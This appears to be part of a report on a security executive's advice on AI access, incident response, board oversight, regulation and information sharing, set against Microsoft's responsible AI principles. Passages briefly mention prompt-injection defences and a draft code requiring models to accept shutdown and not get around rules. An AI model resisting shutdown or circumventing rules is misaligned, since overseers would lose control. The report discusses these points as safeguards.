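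She told Quinn that companies fail when nobody is willing to tell their leaders the truth, and that she would accept losing her Microsoft pay for giving honest feedback. She may well have been frank with her bosses, but she could still have been careful in public, and customers heard only her public statements.

### Six principles for AI

Microsoft has a separate set of responsible AI principles for how it builds and uses AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In the security programme's 2023 launch post, Microsoft promised to secure the AI in its services on the basis of these principles.

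Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, introduces the latest annual transparency report, for 2025–2026, which explains how the company applies its responsible AI principles. Its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, turns these principles into requirements. Teams identify, measure and manage the risks of a system, following a framework from the US standards agency NIST. Before release, a central review checks that they have dealt with the risks appropriately. Some requirements apply to all systems, and Microsoft adds safeguards for uses that could do more harm.

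Microsoft rewrote the Standard for this edition after reviewing more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. One new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft buys from other companies, and it comes closest to the situation of Johnson's customers. Microsoft's staff must study the supplier's documentation, look for risks in their own intended use, tell users about the application's limits and watch for problems after launch. Johnson's advice about knowing which agent is asking for access would fit into the search for risks. The other steps go well beyond anything she has recommended in detail.

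The principles overlap with the security programme most clearly on privacy and security. The new Standard follows Microsoft's security rules for software development more closely than the old one did, and the report also describes defences against prompt injection. Reliability overlaps in part, since an agent that deletes the wrong files does damage whether an attacker tricked it or it made a mistake. Both also require accountability, but the security programme makes executives answerable for meeting security targets, while the AI principles make people answerable for what an AI system does.

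The security programme and the responsible AI principles have little in common on fairness. Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants. The system has its own identity, can open only the applications it needs and keeps a log of everything it does, so it would satisfy a security team. But if it learned from twenty years of hiring decisions that favoured men, it may rank women lower, and no security control would detect this. To find the bias, the company would have to compare the rankings of similar men and women. Conversely, a system that ranks applicants fairly can still leak their addresses.

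Johnson raised this problem early, in a February 2020 post for Microsoft about her conversation with Jane Frankland, who had founded a security testing company. She called "the replication of cultural bias in our AI" a critical concern, and the two agreed that more diverse AI teams could help. Such teams probably can help, since people with different backgrounds may notice different failures, but they still have to test the system, and Johnson's post did not discuss how.

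Her other remarks of this kind concern art. Johnson agreed with Quinn that people shouldn't try to replace every part of humanity with AI. She worried that children were reading far less than they had in 2000, and she liked it when authors stated at the front of a book that they had not used AI. She thought AI had a place in art, but probably not in every part of it. This is a personal view about what people should keep for themselves, and it doesn't correspond to any of Microsoft's six principles.

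Johnson's advice is therefore linked to Microsoft's responsible AI principles mostly because she worked for the company, though her advice on access and identity serves one of them well. Crampton was in charge of responsible AI, and Zunger spoke about reliability and human oversight in much more depth than Johnson did.

Microsoft has gone further since Johnson left. In September 2026, four months after she started at Mastercard, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only complete it by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from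 2027. Because the code covers only how a model behaves, a company that installs such a model would still need to follow Johnson's advice and limit what it can access, in case the training doesn't fully work.

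## What does she ask of boards, regulators and other companies?

Johnson expects some attacks to succeed however carefully a company manages access, so she also asks leaders to prepare for them. She made this case in her June 2025 post on cyber resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it. She observed that many companies have firm plans for fires, floods and earthquakes but improvise when hackers get in.

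### Plan as for a fire

Johnson thinks two mistaken beliefs get in the way. One is that incidents are usually small and easy to contain. She warned that a single stolen login or overlooked setting can grow into a disruption that reaches suppliers and customers, and cited IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. That average doesn't show that small incidents are rare, but even if most are small, a company that plans only for those will be unprepared for a large one.

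The other mistaken belief is that an attack is only the IT department's problem. While engineers look for the intruder, lawyers draft disclosures, finance staff work out the possible losses, and executives make decisions under pressure. Mastercard's chief executive, Miebach (2026), has since also argued in *Cybersecurity Is Economic Security* that security is no longer a matter for the IT department alone.

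Johnson's post recommends five preparations. A company needs a plain-language playbook that names who declares an incident, who contacts regulators, who tells customers and employees, and who approves the messages. It has to keep the playbook current, because staff leave and rules change. It also needs a clear process for making and escalating decisions, and a backup way to communicate if email goes down, such as encrypted messaging or even personal phones. It should decide in advance who speaks for it and who drafts the statements. Finally, business leaders, lawyers, communications staff and security staff should rehearse their response to a simulated attack together.

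She explained her reasoning to the lawyer Erez Liebermann in Afternoon Cyber Tea's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs* (2025): "in times of stress you don't want people making hard decisions". A team with a tested plan already knows when to call the lawyers. Johnson had worked on many incidents at Microsoft and its customers, and had found that large companies were not reliably better prepared than small ones. Some had very capable people who had never tested a plan. Liebermann recommended a plan of 10 to 13 pages for executives and a longer one for the technical team, though he found that people remember the rehearsal better than the document.

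### Letting AI write to the regulator

Johnson wrote that AI will not stop an incident but can make the response faster and better. She expected it to sort through logs and alerts and to play a growing part in communication, "from drafting regulatory updates to triggering stakeholder notifications", but did not say who should check its work.

It would make sense to let AI write the notice and leave a person to send it, because a lawyer can correct a bad draft but nobody can take back a notice that has gone to 40,000 customers. Somebody who knows the investigation would have to trace each factual statement to a log or an investigator, and a lawyer would have to check that the notice covers what the regulator requires. The main danger is that AI will state a suspicion as fact in the draft, since both read equally well. People make this mistake too, as Microsoft did in its explanation of the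 stolen key, which it took months to correct.

Numbers need particular care. Liebermann recalled that the retailer Target gave an early figure for the scale of a breach, then had to replace it with another that was also wrong. When Johnson wrote about incidents at Microsoft, she asked her lawyer to read the text as "a sanity check", even if it raised no legal question. Her habit is a good model for handling AI drafts, which need at least as much checking.

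Johnson's rule is to first tell the public anything that helps customers protect themselves. She would release it quickly and warn that it might change, because the early days of an investigation are messy. She deliberately left regulators' reporting requirements out of this rule.

### The agent on a Friday evening

Johnson's post is about cyberattacks. This hypothetical example, which is not hers, applies it to an AI failure. An online furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer questions about deliveries. After an update on Monday, the agent starts attaching the wrong order records to some replies, so customers receive strangers' names and addresses. A support worker finds out at six on Friday evening, when a customer complains. Nobody has broken in, so the security team has had no alert.

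If the playbook covers only hackers, the support worker may not know that this is an incident. The worker needs to reach someone who can switch off the agent without asking permission, even if customers then get no answers until Monday. If only the supplier can switch it off, the shop needs a phone number that the supplier answers on a Friday night.

The shop also has customers in Europe, so it may have 72 hours to notify a regulator, and most of those hours fall on the weekend. The playbook should name the person who does this and a deputy. Suppose that person drafts the notice with an AI tool, and the draft says 212 customers were affected. The tool counted faulty replies rather than customers, though some replies contained several people's records, and the log it used began only on Wednesday. To catch both errors, a reviewer has to ask where the number came from, not just tidy the wording.

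The supplier may owe the shop compensation for the leak, but the executive who approved the agent should answer to customers and the board, because the shop decided to give the agent access to its order records. Johnson wrote that accountability is shared in the most resilient organisations. That works for preparation, but after a failure it can lead everyone to blame someone else, so her demand for named roles is the better guide. The shop could test its arrangements by rehearsing this case while the person with the authority to stop the agent is on holiday.

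### A question for the board

When Johnson asked Zunger on Afternoon Cyber Tea what boards and chief executives should ask about AI, he suggested the same question he gives CISOs: what can go wrong, and is there a plan for each problem? The question is Zunger's, but Johnson clearly agreed with it, replying that this "applies to everything". He also wanted leaders to ask whether they were comfortable with the plan, because they would have to deal with the consequences, and whether the AI solved a real problem for customers.

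A director needs no technical knowledge to ask this question, but an executive can answer it with just "yes". Boards would learn more by asking to see the plan. Zunger wants a written safety plan for large systems that explains what the team is doing and why, what could go wrong, and what the team would do about it. The furniture shop's directors could check whether it names the person who can stop the agent.

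Johnson advises talking to boards about risk, which they already know how to weigh. She said so to Frank Cilluffo, a former White House official, in Afternoon Cyber Tea's *Cyber and Critical Infrastructure* (2024). In her resilience post, she also asked leaders to show up for the rehearsals, "not just the results", which would let directors see for themselves whether the plan works.

### Some regulation, but less of a patchwork

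Johnson supports some regulation of cybersecurity. She told Cilluffo that Microsoft strongly supported requirements to report cyber incidents. She called the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule that listed companies must disclose serious incidents to investors "a step in the right direction". Her own view was that the rules also needed to be consistent. She thought the American states' separate reporting laws were well intended but onerous, and did not necessarily improve security.

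She took much the same position in Afternoon Cyber Tea's *How Microsoft Is Redefining Global Cyber Defense* (2025), an interview with Amy Hogan-Burney, who leads Microsoft's work on customer security and trust. Johnson said there was "a need for some regulation" but that global companies would face many conflicts if they had to adapt to every government's rules.

These remarks concern cybersecurity in general. Johnson does not appear to have endorsed or opposed any particular AI law, or to have said whether governments should test AI models. She urges companies to make products secure by design, and in 2024 she praised the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which was promoting the idea. She does not seem to have asked for a law requiring it.

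The regulatory burden she complains about is hard to judge from the numbers. Johnson told Liebermann that, according to Microsoft's regulatory team, more than 250 regulations came out worldwide each day and had to be assessed. Two months later Hogan-Burney said that a hundred or more regulations were in force or due within three to five years. They were probably counting different things, and Hogan-Burney's figure seems a better guide to what a company must obey.

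The complaint itself has support outside Microsoft. Aspen Digital's *A Security Symphony* (2024) described the world's cybersecurity rules as "deeply fragmented, inefficient, and often ineffective". Liebermann said CISOs tell him they have to satisfy regulators first and then do what they think security requires.

But Johnson hasn't said how strict consistent rules should be. Cilluffo suggested that federal reporting requirements could override the states' separate breach laws. Johnson agreed with Cilluffo about consistency but didn't say which laws she would give up. The federal rule requires companies to inform investors, while the state laws generally require them to tell the people whose data has leaked. Those people could be worse off if the federal rule simply replaced the state laws.

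Microsoft's *Why international alignment of cybersecurity regulations needs to be a priority* reports that more than 50 CISOs, including Microsoft's, signed a letter asking governments to align their rules. Johnson mentioned "our push" for harmonisation when speaking to Hogan-Burney, so she supported that part of her employer's campaign. This doesn't show that she shares Microsoft's or Mastercard's views on AI law.

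Shortly before joining Mastercard, she told Rubin that its partners should include merchants, banks, technology companies and regulators, and that partnerships "have to be mutually beneficial". Mutual benefit is a reasonable test for a bank or a merchant, but a regulator sometimes has to make Mastercard worse off to benefit somebody else.

### Friends before the attack

Johnson told SecurityWeek that her office at Microsoft answered customers' questions and shared threat intelligence and good practice with them. According to an older biography from M12, she has been on the board of advisors of the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which financial companies share warnings about attacks. In 2025, Last Week in AWS also listed her as an adviser to a cybersecurity centre in Washington state.

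She wants companies to make these connections early. "The worst time to build a relationship is when you need one," she told Cilluffo, quoting an old saying. In Afternoon Cyber Tea's *Code War with Allie Mellen* (2026), she advised CISOs to have a connection to the FBI or their own country's police. Mellen, a security analyst, argued in that interview that the makers of AI models have a responsibility to find out how effectively attackers can use them, since an attack by an AI agent may look much like any other. Johnson said this made sense. That is about as close as she has come to asking AI developers to share information on misuse.

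Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, applied the idea of having friends to countries in Afternoon Cyber Tea's *Nurturing Trust in Cybersecurity* (2024). When Russian hacktivists attacked Estonia in 2007, in a dispute over a statue of a Red Army soldier, the country cut itself off from outside internet traffic to keep its internal communications working. Foreign experts came to help, and Estonia did not give in over the statue. Healey called this "soft power", the ability to get what you want by attraction instead of force. He thought it also explained why Microsoft, Google and other companies had helped Ukraine so much.

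Johnson liked the idea and said people had seen Ukraine as a "virtuous cause". She thought the United States had come to rely too much on its military and too little on diplomacy, so ambassadors for cyber issues were badly needed. But help that depends on sympathy does not reach everyone. Healey himself said Ukraine would not have received it under a regime nobody liked, and a small company that makes door hinges may have no well-known supporters.

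In her May 2026 essay, Johnson argued that larger companies should support smaller ones that cannot afford their own defences. Doing so is partly in their own interest, because criminals can use data stolen from one organisation to attack others. Mellen gave the example of NotPetya, a destructive attack that began at a small, family-run Ukrainian maker of tax software and spread far beyond it. Johnson did not say how much help the larger companies owe or who should pay for it.

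Healey's work suggests a cheap way to do it. When he and his colleagues asked experts what had done most for defenders at the largest scale and lowest cost, the top answer was Windows Update and other automatic updates. Microsoft made one difficult change, and about a billion users and devices benefited without anyone having to hire staff. Johnson agreed, and suggested getting rid of passwords as another such change. Changes like these probably help the hinge maker more than an invitation to a threat-sharing group would, because it has nobody to read the group's warnings.

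### When companies keep quiet

A serious weakness of voluntary cooperation is that the company with the most useful information may have the strongest reasons to hide it. Liebermann described a CISO who was thinking of waiting to tell his own company's lawyers about incidents, because they immediately wanted to notify a regulator. A CISO who hesitates to tell his colleagues is unlikely to warn a competitor. The security researcher Troy Hunt also discussed why organisations hesitate to notify victims, according to The CyberWire's summary of his appearance on Johnson's podcast.

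Cilluffo said he had been slow to accept regulation, but he compared a data breach to a public health incident. A breach affects so many other people that the company has a duty to disclose it. Even cooperation that looks voluntary may depend on law. Jen Easterly, who led CISA, told the Council on Foreign Relations that collaboration between government and business in the United States was working partly because new laws had given her agency the power to organise it.

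Johnson supports reporting requirements, so she doesn't rely on goodwill alone. She also wants less blame. She told Liebermann that "systems are at fault, not humans", except in cases of negligence, and that people will not be open if they expect punishment. This should help inside a company, where an engineer who isn't afraid for her job will report a mistake sooner. It does much less about lawsuits, fines and lost customers, which give the company itself good reasons to keep quiet. Johnson pointed out that even the best-rated carmakers have recalls, though openness isn't the only reason for them, since a regulator in the United States can order a recall.
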